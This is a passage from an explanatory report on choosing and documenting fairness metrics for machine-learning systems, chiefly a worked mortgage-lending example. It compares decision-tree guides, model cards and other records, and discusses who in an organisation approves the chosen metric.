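| Yes-or-no output: precision or recall? | Precision: predictive parity. Recall: equal opportunity or equalized odds, depending on which errors matter. Both: equal accuracy, or equal F1 if one outcome is much more common |
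| Score output: precision or recall? | Precision: calibration. Recall: equal AUC, or a similar measure if one outcome is much more common. Both: balance for the positive class, the negative class or both |

### The loan model in the trees

The lender with 1,000 applicants in each of groups A and B can start with the Aequitas tree. It chooses to compare errors rather than representation, trusts its repayment records, and treats a loan as assistive because approval benefits the applicant. The model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants, so the lender can serve most people "in need", which here has to mean those who would repay. That leaves the tree's last question, which has three possible answers.

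| Whose treatment matters most | What the lender compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Creditworthy people refused, as a share of all applicants | 12% | 6% |
| People refused a loan | Share who would have repaid | 30% | 8.6% |
| People who would repay | Share refused | 20% | 20% |

If the lender cares most about people who would repay, the model is fair. With either of the other answers, the model is unfair and group A appears worse off, even though it gets twice as many loans. Group A has more creditworthy applicants, so the model can refuse more of them by mistake. A lender that picked one of those two measures without working through the numbers could "correct" the model in favour of the group that already does better.

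The lender's first answer was also open to dispute, because the City of Amsterdam uses loans to illustrate both branches, once for equal access and once for women being wrongly refused. The representation branch would lead the lender to demographic parity, which its model does not satisfy.

Even two end points that look identical can lead to different conclusions. Equal recall and equal false negative rates are the same condition when equality is exact, because one rate is 1 minus the other. But Saleiro and colleagues measure disparity as a ratio and let the user set a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.8, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair. If a model approves 95% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 90% in the other, the recall ratio is 0.95 and the model passes. The false negative rates are 5% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5, so the model fails on that metric.

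The lender uses the Fairness Compass to choose a metric. It has no policy of boosting either group, believes that the base rates of 60% and 30% reflect real differences in repayment, considers its records reliable, and has no explaining variable to adjust for. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest recall for loans. Because the model's output is yes or no and the lender focuses on creditworthy people who are refused, the Compass leads to equal opportunity. The model passes, with recall of 80% in both groups.

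The answer to the final question again decides the result. Ruf and Detyniecki advise keeping both error rates equal in high-risk applications and relaxing this in low-risk ones. If the lender regards a mortgage as high-risk, it arrives at equalized odds, which the model fails. Ruf and Detyniecki do not define "high-risk", so the lender can decide whether the model passes by how it classifies the mortgage.

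### When the lender distrusts its records

Suppose the lender discovers that its staff gave borrowers in group A extra time to pay but recorded the same late payments in group B as defaults. A model trained on those records will underrate applicants similar to those group B borrowers. If 100 of the 640 people in group B whom the lender counts as correctly refused would have repaid, group B has 400 creditworthy applicants, of whom 240 got loans. The true positive rate is then 60%, rather than the 80% that the lender calculates from its records.

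On the Fairness Compass, the lender now answers that it has no reliable record of the outcome and moves to metrics based on selection rates. The simplest is demographic parity, so a model that passed when the lender trusted its records now fails. The lender's earlier answer about whether the difference in base rates was real also depended on those records, because they were its only source for the rates. A developer using the Compass should probably decide whether the labels are reliable first.

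If the lender distrusts its labels, the Aequitas tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which is much harder to apply because it requires a causal model of how group membership affects income, savings, employment and repayment. The City of Amsterdam acknowledges that people rarely agree on such a model. It also tells developers that they can generally trust the labels in most datasets, which is poor advice if "trust" means only that the entries are accurate. Accurate entries can still measure the wrong thing, as they did in the hospital algorithm that used accurate spending records to predict cost instead of illness.

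Barr and colleagues give the lender nearly the opposite advice. They recommend measures of individual fairness when nobody suspects bias in the data, and group measures when someone does, because group measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Individual measures don't make this comparison and only check whether similar applicants get similar decisions, so the criticism is fair. But the comparison doesn't help when the recorded outcomes are themselves biased, and in that case Ruf and Detyniecki's advice is sounder.

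The rest of the flowchart directs the suspicious lender to use a score, because its base rates differ, and then to equal AUC, because Barr and colleagues associate loan repayment with recall and the numbers of repayers and defaulters are fairly close. Equal AUC is an odd criterion for loans. If the lender subtracted the same amount from every group B applicant's score, group B's ranking and AUC would stay the same, but fewer of its members would clear the cut-off. The lender would also still have to turn the score into a decision to approve or refuse.

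Barr and colleagues' reason for choosing recall also differs from Ruf and Detyniecki's. They say that wrong predictions about repayment can be very costly, which sounds more like a concern about defaults. If "positive" means defaulting, recall is the share of defaulters the model catches, which is 70% in group A and 91% in group B. The lender would then fail the equal recall test, which it passed when "positive" meant repaying.

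### How far the procedures agree

| Use | Aequitas tree | Fairness Compass | Barr's flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, records trusted | Equal false negative rates | Equal opportunity | Similar treatment of similar applicants |
| Loans, records distrusted | Counterfactual fairness | Demographic parity | Equal AUC |
| Predicting reoffending | One of three false positive measures | Demographic parity or predictive parity | Equal AUC |
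| Hiring | Demographic parity or equal recall | Demographic parity | Demographic parity |

Aequitas and the Compass agree on the loan model as long as the lender trusts its records and cares most about creditworthy applicants. If the lender distrusts its records, all three procedures give different answers.

For reoffending, the last question on the punitive branch of the Aequitas tree restates the COMPAS dispute. The tree recommends equal false discovery rates, Northpointe's test, to users concerned about the people who receive the intervention, and equal false positive rates, ProPublica's test, to users concerned about people who should not receive it. Both sides can use the tree to see what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right. The Compass recommends precision for punitive uses, but Ruf and Detyniecki also give reoffending as a case where the true outcome may never be known,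 and users who answer the Compass's questions on that basis are led to selection rates instead.

The procedures agree most on hiring, largely because a law or company policy often already calls for selecting groups at similar rates, which leaves fewer choices open.

### Hiring, fraud investigations and medical triage

The three uses below differ in who suffers from each error.

| Use | "Positive" means | A false positive harms | A false negative harms |
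|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Invited to interview | The employer, and a better candidate who loses the place | A qualified applicant |
| Fraud detection | Flagged for investigation | An honest claimant | The insurer or the public purse |
| Medical triage | Treated as urgent | Other patients, who wait longer | A seriously ill patient |

**Hiring.** An employer that worries about overlooking qualified people has reason to use equal opportunity, but it rarely has a reliable label because it knows only whom it hired in the past and not who would have done the job well. The City of Amsterdam therefore suggests demographic parity for a company that has hired almost no women as software engineers. Whether to compare numbers or proportions matters a great deal in small pools. In an example from Ruf and Detyniecki, ten women and two men apply. Inviting two of each means inviting 20% of the women and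 100% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.2. Inviting five women and one man gives both groups a 50% chance. Developers should also check the legal rule behind a branch. Barr and colleagues describe the US guidelines as allowing a difference of up to 20% between groups' chances of acceptance. A developer could misread that as 20 percentage points, but the four-fifths rule uses a ratio.

In fraud detection, a flag can delay payment and lead to demands for documents, so the main concern is wrongly flagging honest people. In Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance example, where fraud is equally common among men and women, the model flags 43% of women's legitimate claims and 21% of men's. Its precision is also lower for women, at 25% compared with 54% for men.

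When fraud rates differ between groups, the insurer has to choose between equal precision and equal false positive rates. Suppose each group files 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent in group A and 50 in group B, and the model catches 60% of the fraud in both. If precision is 40% in both groups, the model flags 10% of honest claimants in group A and 4.7% in group B. If it flags 10% of honest claimants in both, precision in group B drops to 24%. As in the COMPAS dispute, equal false positive rates better protect people who have done nothing wrong, while equal precision helps investigators because they can treat every flag alike.

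The City of Amsterdam points out that false discovery rates are easier to calculate because they need outcomes only for people who were investigated, but this advantage should not by itself decide the choice of metric. When fraud is uncommon, nearly all unflagged claims are honest, so the insurer can still estimate the false positive rate quite well. If it treated all 850 unflagged claims in group A as honest, it would get 9.6% instead of the true 10%.

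In medical triage, missing a seriously ill patient is usually the worst error, and Barr and colleagues recommend equal opportunity when false negatives matter most. They also suggest checking that patients the model rates as negative are equally likely to be well in each group. Neither condition is enough for safety. For example, a model that missed 30% of urgent cases in every group would satisfy equal opportunity.

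Doctors also have a reason to want calibration, so that the same score means the same risk for every patient. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening, in which a model without race and ethnicity among its inputs misjudges risk for some groups. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one that could be expected to do them more harm than good. With calibrated scores and a single cut-off, patients at equal risk get equal treatment, but the share of ill patients identified can still differ between groups. A hospital could reasonably check calibration first and then treat a large gap in missed cases as a sign that it needs better information about one group. It would also have to decide what counts as urgent. If the label is hospital admission, it records doctors' decisions,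 including their mistakes.

### Recommender systems

A recommender produces a ranked list, so there is often no single approval or refusal to enter in the four cells of a confusion matrix. In an invented example, a recruiter sees ten candidates, with five men in the first five places and five women in the next five. An auditor who treats appearing on the list as the decision would find men and women equally represented, but recruiters look more closely at the top. Under the logarithmic discount that researchers commonly use to weight search results by position, the women get 35% of the attention. A metric for this use has to compare exposure, preferably over many lists, because a candidate missing from one may appear near the top of another.

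The comparison can also account for merit. For job advertisements, Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that an ad should reach the same share of men and women with relevant profiles, but that differences in how many unsuitable men and women see it may be acceptable. This is equal opportunity, with being shown the ad, rather than being approved, as the favorable outcome.

The other complication is that a system can treat more than one group unfairly. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a Danish recruitment agency with a database of more than 160,000 CVs. Its system scores how well each job seeker's CV matches a job posting and shows the best matches to recruiters, who contact candidates for companies. A metric that equalises exposure for job seekers does not measure whether small firms get candidates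 as good as those sent to large ones. Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people from all three groups and set out to match their concerns to types of metric, rather than find one best metric for all hiring. They caution that losing a job opportunity to discrimination is a more severe harm than most of those the other parties face.

Their recruitment survey also shows why an auditor should not assume which groups to compare. Of 246 job seekers, 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and age was by far the most common suspected cause. The respondents came from the agency's own panel, so the percentage may not hold for job seekers in general. Still, an exposure metric calculated only by sex and ethnicity would miss differences by age.

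### Language models

Many different outputs can be acceptable when a language model writes a letter, summarises a file or answers a question. Without a recorded correct outcome, a developer cannot calculate a true positive rate. Barr and colleagues leave generative models out of their flowchart and say that developing a selection method for them is crucial.

A sensible first step is to identify the harm a particular use could cause. The City of Amsterdam's categories of harm include unfair allocation of a resource, worse service for some groups, stereotyping and denigration. The city notes that most fairness research covers allocation and quality of service, while stereotyping and denigration are most common with text and images. The lender from the loan example would need several tests if it used one language model for several tasks.

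| Task for the model | Main harm | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend approval or refusal | Unfair allocation | The loan metrics, calculated on the final decisions |
| Summarise applications for staff | Unfair allocation, indirectly | Change only the applicant's name and compare the summaries and the staff's decisions |
| Answer customers in several languages | Worse service | Compare the share of correct answers in each language |
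| Write stories for advertisements | Stereotyping | Count which groups appear in which roles |

The first task ends in a decision, so the usual metrics apply even though a language model made the recommendation. In the second, the model makes no decision, but its summary can still change who gets a loan if it mentions one applicant's missed payments and omits another's. The name test detects only differences that depend on the name, so it can miss bias that works through an address or writing style.

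Ready-made tests are useful only if they resemble the task. StereoTales, the 2026 dataset for finding stereotypes in generated stories, would suit the advertising task. But a good result on it would be weak evidence about loan recommendations, because a model can avoid stereotypes in fiction and still rate some applicants lower. The same caution applies when a developer quotes a model's published bias score without describing the use.

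### Objections to decision trees

The most serious criticism is that a tree can present a political choice as a technical one. Ruf and Detyniecki describe choosing a metric with the Compass as "a simple, straightforward procedure." Following the arrows is simple, but the question about base rates requires a political judgement about whether a gap is an injustice. Ruf and Detyniecki explain the two worldviews behind that question and say that the Compass is not meant to impose one solution. But a busy team may click through it quickly and then report that "the tool" chose demographic parity.

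The people who draw a tree also build their own judgements into it, often through the order of the questions. In the flowchart by Barr and colleagues, a user whose groups have unequal base rates moves to a score before reaching the question about false positives and false negatives. A critic with ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS could therefore never arrive at equal false positive rates. Barr and colleagues consider such measures inappropriate when base rates are unequal, which is itself one side of the COMPAS dispute. They acknowledge that their flowchart may be too prescriptive in some cases and that they drew mainly on literature from Western countries.

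The decision trees leave out much of what matters. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices and assumptions, often implicit, behind a prediction-based decision. Nearly every path through the trees ends in a metric, and none ends in advice not to build the system. The trees also do not settle how large a gap is tolerable. The City of Amsterdam says there is no widely accepted way to set that threshold and advises against adopting the four-fifths rule by default. Someone must also choose the reference group, which can change the ratio. Saleiro and colleagues allow the largest group, the historically favoured group or the group with the lowest value on the metric.

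Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that tests for discrimination may not reduce to a metric, because European courts judge case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be to count and whether the organisation can justify it. The trees have no branch for justification. A US mortgage lender with an impact ratio of 0.5 might still defend its policy by showing that the policy serves a legitimate need that a less discriminatory one would not meet. Conversely, a lender that passes the metric at the end of its path may still have broken the law. A tree can help an organisation decide what to measure, but not whether its policy is lawful.

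Defenders can reply that people make these choices anyway, and that recording them at least lets others contest them. The online version of the Compass lets a developer highlight the path and attach a reason to each answer, and Ruf and Detyniecki want organisations to share this record with users. If the lender publishes "we trust our repayment records," a consumer group can respond with evidence that staff recorded late payments differently for group B. Without the published record, the consumer group might not know that the metric depended on repayment records.

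This argument supports writing down the path more strongly than it supports trusting the metric the path leads to. A lender that already knows its model passes equal opportunity and fails demographic parity can choose answers that lead to equal opportunity, and its record would look the same as an honest one. Answering the questions before testing the model and dating the answers would make this harder. Critics also need access to the record and to someone with the power to change the decision. Somebody also has to do the work, and *FairCompass* (2023), an auditing tool that builds on the Compass, describes fairness as a task often left to individual practitioners, with high effort and little reward.

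It may be better to follow more than one path through a tree. In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng advises users of a pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University who cannot answer a question to explain why, try both branches, and compare the metrics they reach. The lender would then have to report both its equal approval rates for creditworthy applicants and its impact ratio of 0.5, and explain why it prioritised one over the other. Cheng's last step is to pick whichever definition the user likes better. This makes clear how much judgement is involved, but it also lets the lender pick the metric it passes, unless someone outside the team sees both results.

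## Written records of the chosen metric and its reasons

Outsiders can judge the lender's choice of metric only if the lender publishes its results and its reasons. Researchers have designed several kinds of record that could hold this information. Some require the developer to justify the metric, while others let the developer report a number without explanation.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best known of these records, a one- to two-page document that accompanies a trained model. It was meant to let people compare models on how well they work for different groups as well as on overall accuracy. Seven of the card's nine sections matter more for fairness than the other two, on model details and training data, which mainly describe how the developer built the model.

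| Section | What the developer reports | Reasons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Uses, users and uses to avoid | Only why the model exists |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that could affect performance, and those tested | How the developer identified them, and why it tested these |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds and uncertainty | Why these measures over others, and why these thresholds |
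| Evaluation data | Test datasets and how the developer prepared them | Why these datasets |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | None |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms and mitigations | None |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups and further tests needed | None |

The card's metrics section has the closest thing to a prompt for a metric rationale, the written reasons for using one fairness metric and rejecting others. But the prompt is about performance in general, so a developer can answer that accuracy is the usual measure for this kind of model and never mention fairness. The card also has no place to record a tolerance, so a reader who sees true positive rates of 80% and 74% for two groups can't tell whether the developer considers that gap acceptable.

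For models that make yes-or-no decisions, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the model card list four error rates and explain which ones the developer prioritised. In the loan example, the false negative and false discovery rates are equal across groups, so a card that listed only those two would show no difference between the groups. Even a card with all four would omit the impact ratio of 0.5, because that ratio compares selection rates rather than error rates.

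Mitchell and colleagues give few reasons for the metrics in their own sample cards. Their card for a smile detector lists all four error rates by age and gender and explains that together they cover the different errors a classifier can make, but it does not rank them. In the accompanying paper, they suggest that the model may suit uses where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, such as picking out fun moments, but they left this off the card. Their second card, for a model that detects toxic comments, describes what its metric measures without explaining why they preferred it.

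The request for results on combinations of groups comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for factory work, but the judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. A model card with separate rows for sex and race could hide the same pattern.

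The *Annotated Model Card Template* from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, divides the work of writing a model card between several roles. The developer supplies the evaluation results, and a "sociotechnic", who considers the model's effects on society, writes about bias and risks. The developer should "ideally" work with the others to define the metrics. Otherwise, the person who understands the harm may have no say in how the developer measures it.

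### Records that require reasons

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for the UK public sector, asks project teams to write a Fairness Position Statement. The team names its fairness criteria in plain, non-technical language, explains why it chose them, and publishes the statement so that everyone affected can review it. For example, a lender might write that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group, and that, because repayment rates differ between the groups, it does not try to approve the same share of each.

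The team writes the statement after its decisions are final, so the statement makes the choice visible, but writing it has little chance of improving that choice. Leslie and colleagues do ask teams to repeat a separate bias assessment throughout the project. Their instructions for the statement don't mention rejected metrics or a tolerance, so a team could leave both out.

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, set out the AI Assessment Catalog of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which is much more demanding. A developer begins by rating the need for protection against unfairness as low, medium or high, and can stop if it is low. A loan model would not qualify as low, because its output affects what people are able to do. The developer then works through four steps:

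1. Identify the groups that the system could disadvantage.
2. Describe in words what fairness means for this use, including which differences in treatment are acceptable and which are not.
3. Translate that description into a formal definition and a metric, and explain how they fit it.
4. Set and justify a target interval for the metric.

Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate the second step with an insurer that may reasonably base prices on age but should not base car insurance prices on gender. As with the decision trees, following the steps in order makes it harder for a developer to pick a metric just because the model passes it.

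The catalogue also requires developers to document how they handle conflicting definitions, "if applicable." An appendix lists 19 legitimate definitions, and a developer who uses none of them has to explain why. But equal opportunity and demographic parity are both on the list, so a lender that chose equal opportunity could argue that it had only one definition and therefore no conflict to explain.

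Once the system is running, the developer has to check the metric at intervals it has justified and document any target it misses. It also has to assign people to watch for outside changes that alter what fairness requires, such as a new law. The removal of the "effects test" from US credit regulations in 2026 was a change of this kind. (The bias profile that some standards require is similar to the Fraunhofer record.)

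*Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow* (Harrison, Hanson and Ur, 2019) proposes documenting the models a developer rejected. It points out that in the COMPAS dispute, the public never learned which other models Northpointe had considered or why it chose its definition of fairness. The paper is a research agenda without a finished form, but the loan example gives an idea of what one might contain.

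| Option | Loans (A; B) | Creditworthy people refused (A; B) | Borrowers who default (A; B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 600; 300 | 120; 60 | 120; 60 |
| Approve more of group B until both error rates match | 600; 450 | 120; 60 | 120; 210 |
| Approve fewer of group A until false positive rates match, keeping precision at 80% | 171; 300 | 463; 60 | 34; 60 |

This comparison is more useful than a list of metrics because it shows how each choice would affect people, but it is easy to manipulate. Harrison and colleagues warn that a developer could make its preferred model look better by presenting it next to bad ones. The third option above has this effect because no lender would seriously consider refusing 463 creditworthy people in group A. A balanced table would also include realistic alternatives, such as a model that used rent payments to identify more creditworthy applicants in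 group B.

A written reason can also be poor, but putting it on paper lets readers see how weak it is. *Fair by design* (2024), a paper on building a structured argument that a system is fair, uses the example of a tool that predicts which diabetes patients will develop high blood pressure. It explains that the researchers picked their models because they were among the most common for diabetes-related problems, and chose their benchmarks in much the same way. The paper itself criticises this habit, since a popular model may not be the fairest one for the patients concerned.

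Developers who find that a model fails their fairness metric often turn to a bias mitigation method, an algorithm that adjusts the data, the training or the model's decisions. Each method enforces a particular definition of fairness, which may not be the one the developer chose. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) designed a six-part form for describing these methods. It includes the method's fairness definition, the kinds of groups it can handle, and whether it guarantees that the model will meet the definition or only moves the model towards it. They published 24 completed sheets on a searchable website.

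The BiMi Sheet is a form meant to fill gaps in the documentation of fairness methods. Its creators checked the online documentation for 20 methods in five software toolkits. They could not find how three of the methods defined fairness, or which combinations of protected characteristics 13 of them could handle. A lender that had chosen equal opportunity could easily install a method that enforces demographic parity, and its written rationale would then describe a different model from the one in use. A BiMi Sheet would help the lender avoid this mistake, but not decide whether equal opportunity was right for loans.

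| Record | Who writes it, and when | Main readers | Rejected metrics recorded? | Tolerance set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer, on release | People choosing or using the model | Partly, in the reasons for the measures | No |
| Fairness Position Statement | Project team, once it has chosen the criteria | People affected by the system | Not required | Not required |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Developer, during development and use | Assessors and auditors | Only if definitions conflict or none is from the list | Yes, with reasons |
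| Harrison's proposal | Data scientist, when choosing a model | Regulators and the public | Yes, through the rejected models | Not specified |
| BiMi Sheet | Usually the method's creator, on publication | Developers choosing a method | No | No |

None of these records does everything the lender needs. Only the Fraunhofer catalogue requires a tolerance, but it is written for auditors. The Fairness Position Statement reaches applicants but can omit the tolerance. A lender could combine them by keeping a full record for auditors and publishing a plain-language version.

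### A record for the loan model

The invented record below assumes that the loans are mortgages in the United States and that the lender trusts its repayment data.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The model approves or refuses mortgage applications. A wrong refusal can cost someone a home. A wrong approval can end in default, which harms both the borrower and the lender. |
| Dates | Metric and reasons: 2 March. Test results added: 16 March. |
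| Groups | A and B, as applicants describe themselves on the form. Test data: 1,000 applicants from each. |
| Label | "Repaid" means no payment more than 90 days late in the first two years. For refused applicants, this is an estimate from their loans elsewhere. Known weakness: staff can grant extra time to pay. A check of 200 files found no difference between groups. |
| Chosen metric | Equal opportunity, because the lender's main concern is that creditworthy people in one group could face more wrongful refusals. Result: 80% approved in each group. |
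| Rejected: demographic parity | Repayment rates differ, so even a model with no errors would have an impact ratio of 0.5. The lender still reports the ratio, because it could support a claim under the Fair Housing Act. Result: 0.5. |
| Rejected: equalized odds | Matching both error rates would mean 150 more loans in group B, all to people who would default. Result: false positive rates of 30% and 8.6%. |
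| Rejected: predictive parity | It covers only approved applicants, so it could miss wrongful refusals. Result: 80% in each group. |
| Tolerance | A gap of no more than 5 percentage points in true positive rates, in either direction. |
| Owner | The head of mortgage lending, who answers objections and can suspend the model. |
| Review | Every year, or sooner if the gap exceeds 5 points, fair-lending law changes, or anyone finds that staff treated late payments differently in the two groups. |

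The lender could instead have published a single line:

> Equal opportunity difference: 0.00. Passed.

That line is accurate, but it leaves out the groups, the meaning of "creditworthy" and the impact ratio. It would also look the same if the label were wrong, as in the earlier scenario, where staff gave only group A extra time to pay. A reader of the full record would know that extra time was a possible weakness, that the lender had checked only 200 files, and whom to ask about them. The full record could still be wrong, since a careless check of those files would have missed the problem.

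Colleagues also need to know why a metric was chosen. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of people who build recommender systems at large technology companies, found that they had trouble adapting fairness metrics that others in their organisation had developed. A new employee at the lender who saw only "0.00, passed" might apply the same test to a fraud detector, where the main worry is false accusations.

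The tolerance also needs a reason. A gap of 5 points means that 15 more of group B's 300 creditworthy applicants are refused than if the rates matched, which the lender may or may not find acceptable. The figure also has to allow for chance. Suppose the model really does approve 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. In a test with 600 such applicants from group A and 300 from group B, the standard error of the gap is

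√(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The measured gap would then exceed 5 points by chance in about 8% of tests. With a stricter tolerance of 2 points, this model would fail nearly half the time despite having no true gap. Testing four times as many applicants would halve the standard error, so a lender that wants a strict tolerance needs a large test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals for this reason. The real margin of error is even wider because the lender doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

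The tolerance in the record is the lender's own promise about when it will act, and staying within it does not protect the lender from a lawsuit. Harrison and colleagues note that US courts have found differences of 1% sufficient for a claim under employment discrimination law.

### Cards written by software

Writing these records takes time, so researchers have tried having language models do it. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a system that finds relevant passages in a model's paper and code repository and uses them to answer 31 questions. Human raters gave cards from the best language model 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for cards that people had written. Accuracy scores were almost the same, at 6.56 and 6.66 respectively.

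*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets assembled from their papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. Ten language models then wrote cards from the papers alone. On average, they filled in more than 70% of the expected information on model details and performance results, but less than half on ethical considerations and maintenance plans. The benchmark has no field for why a developer chose a metric, so a card could score perfectly without giving that reason.

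Some of the software-generated text for the harder fields had little basis in the sources. Zhang and colleagues used three smaller models to draft the reference cards, and the drafts on ethical considerations were strikingly similar. The similarity came mostly from filler rather than agreement, because the sources contained little on the subject. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

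Giving the best-performing model all three sources instead of just the paper changed two human raters' average scores by only about 0.02 on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble finding information scattered across long documents. Stronger models should be better at that, but they still can't extract reasons that nobody wrote down.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) generated cards for 48 popular models from the files in their repositories. The software filled in the decision thresholds section for 15 models, while people had filled it in for only three. The generated cards also often included developers' reasons for choosing their training data, but only because the software had access to the developers' papers. When Toma and colleagues removed the papers from the 26 repositories that had one, the software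 could not produce a reason for any of those models.

Automatically generated documentation can also contain made-up reasons. A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 generated cards entirely correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the others. About 23% of the errors were plausible but unsupported claims, such as one about a model's language specialisation based only on its name. Toma and colleagues also tested a tool meant to rearrange existing cards without adding anything. It added unsupported content most often to the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. Like the reasons for choosing a metric, these sections describe people's intentions.

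Suppose a lender's files contain only the line "Equal opportunity difference: 0.00. Passed." A language model could easily add that the lender chose equal opportunity to protect creditworthy applicants. That may be true, but the lender may instead have tried five metrics and kept the one its lending model passed. The files wouldn't show which happened, and a reader would probably mistake the invented reason for the lender's own.

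In interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), many practitioners said their organisations did not formally document fairness requirements and often relied on internal meetings. If someone took minutes at those meetings, software could summarise them. Otherwise, it should leave the reason for the metric blank and send the question to the owner while people still remember the answer. Software can safely do more with the parts of the record that come from data, such as calculating the error rates, updating the results after each test and warning the owner when the gap exceeds 5 points.

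## Who takes part in the choice and who approves it

An applicant who read the lender's record would learn that the head of mortgage lending owns the fairness metric, but not who suggested equal opportunity, whether anyone in group B had a say, or who could have rejected the choice.

Two frameworks together cover most of the questions about who takes part in choosing a fairness metric and who approves it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit in which a dedicated team of employees examines a system before launch. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) presents a fairness checklist developed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

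### From the first proposal to review

The table combines the two frameworks into one process.

| Step | Who does the work | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the use | The product team describes the system; auditors assess its likely effects on society | An ethics board reviews the project and records its views |
| Identifying affected groups | Auditors, with independent experts and members of marginalised groups | No one named |
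| Proposing metrics | The product team | The product manager, who adapts the checklist to the product |
| Consultation | The product team asks affected groups, experts and colleagues | The product team, by default |
| Approving the metric | No one named | No one named |
| Testing | Auditors, who rate each risk by its likelihood and severity | Auditors |
| Release | Auditors and engineers write a plan to fix what the tests found | Senior leaders |
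| Review | The product team monitors its fairness criteria | No one named |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the early steps with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The audit finds that the smile detector works less well for some groups, and the consultancy can retrain it on more varied faces. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The consultancy might delay or cancel this project. The decision trees include neither option, so a team should define how the system will be used before consulting one.

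A team's list of affected groups should include combinations of those groups, as a model card does. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that people at a particular intersection of race, gender and age may face the greatest risk.

Teams following the checklist define fairness criteria, but it contains no metrics or thresholds. Some practitioners had worried that a fixed target would be easy to game. Raji and colleagues also do not specify a metric, though they want auditors to interview staff and bring out the values behind it. They recognise that engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough, and suggest the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

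That leaves no one to approve the choice. The lender could have the head of mortgage lending approve the metric and the tolerance before anyone tests the model. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch, such as the head of compliance, should also approve them. One practitioner told Madaio and colleagues that product managers' incentives push them to look as if they have done the right thing. Internal auditors are not fully independent either because, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, they share an interest with the organisation they audit. However, they can see training data and earlier versions of a model that outsiders usually cannot.

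### How companies divide the work

Practitioners told Madaio and colleagues that fairness work mostly depended on a few committed individuals, and that problems often came to light because colleagues happened to sit near each other. One person described being "the annoying squeaky wheel" for speaking up, and others feared that doing so would hurt their careers. After launch, product teams typically monitored adoption, revenue and speed but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

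Many of the practitioners thought a formal checklist would help because employees could then raise concerns as part of the process instead of as personal objections. They had seen this happen with accessibility, where teams that once released products with known problems now hold them back. But no team had yet used the checklist, and checklists have failed elsewhere. Airline pilots missed critical actions because they skipped or merged items that seemed redundant. A general checklist also has to fit the product, and *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt one.

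The more recent *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* draws on interviews with 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Every company had a fairness team, but it usually gave feedback only once the model was running with real users, and most of the engineers could decide whether to act on it. One engineer would normally remove a single feature on request, but said anything that took a lot of work would need a wider discussion. So in practice the engineers chose the metrics. They typically started with metrics from earlier projects and had written more than five new ones by the end.

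Lawyers joined at the start, when engineers were requesting data, and gave clear answers with reasons. The engineers accepted it when lawyers said no. Fairness teams, by contrast, sometimes used unfamiliar terms or commented on designs that had already changed. Several engineers wanted the fairness team to join earlier and to issue guidelines as clear as the lawyers'. Clear guidelines are harder to write for a contested choice of metric than for data access. But a fairness team could at least join when the lawyers do and have the power to hold up a release.

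The interviews date from 2022, and the researchers spoke only to technical staff, so fairness teams might describe the relationship differently. The problem also occurs outside recommender systems. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* compares its results with those of *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), in which practitioners called meetings between teams and taught colleagues about fairness on their own initiative. They did this on top of full-time jobs, usually with little recognition.

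The people the system classifies have little role in any of these accounts. Most of the practitioners who worked on the checklist expected consultation to be difficult, because they lacked the resources or did not know how to do it. Researchers have tried consultation on a small scale, mostly with credit decisions.

### Eighteen people negotiate a credit metric

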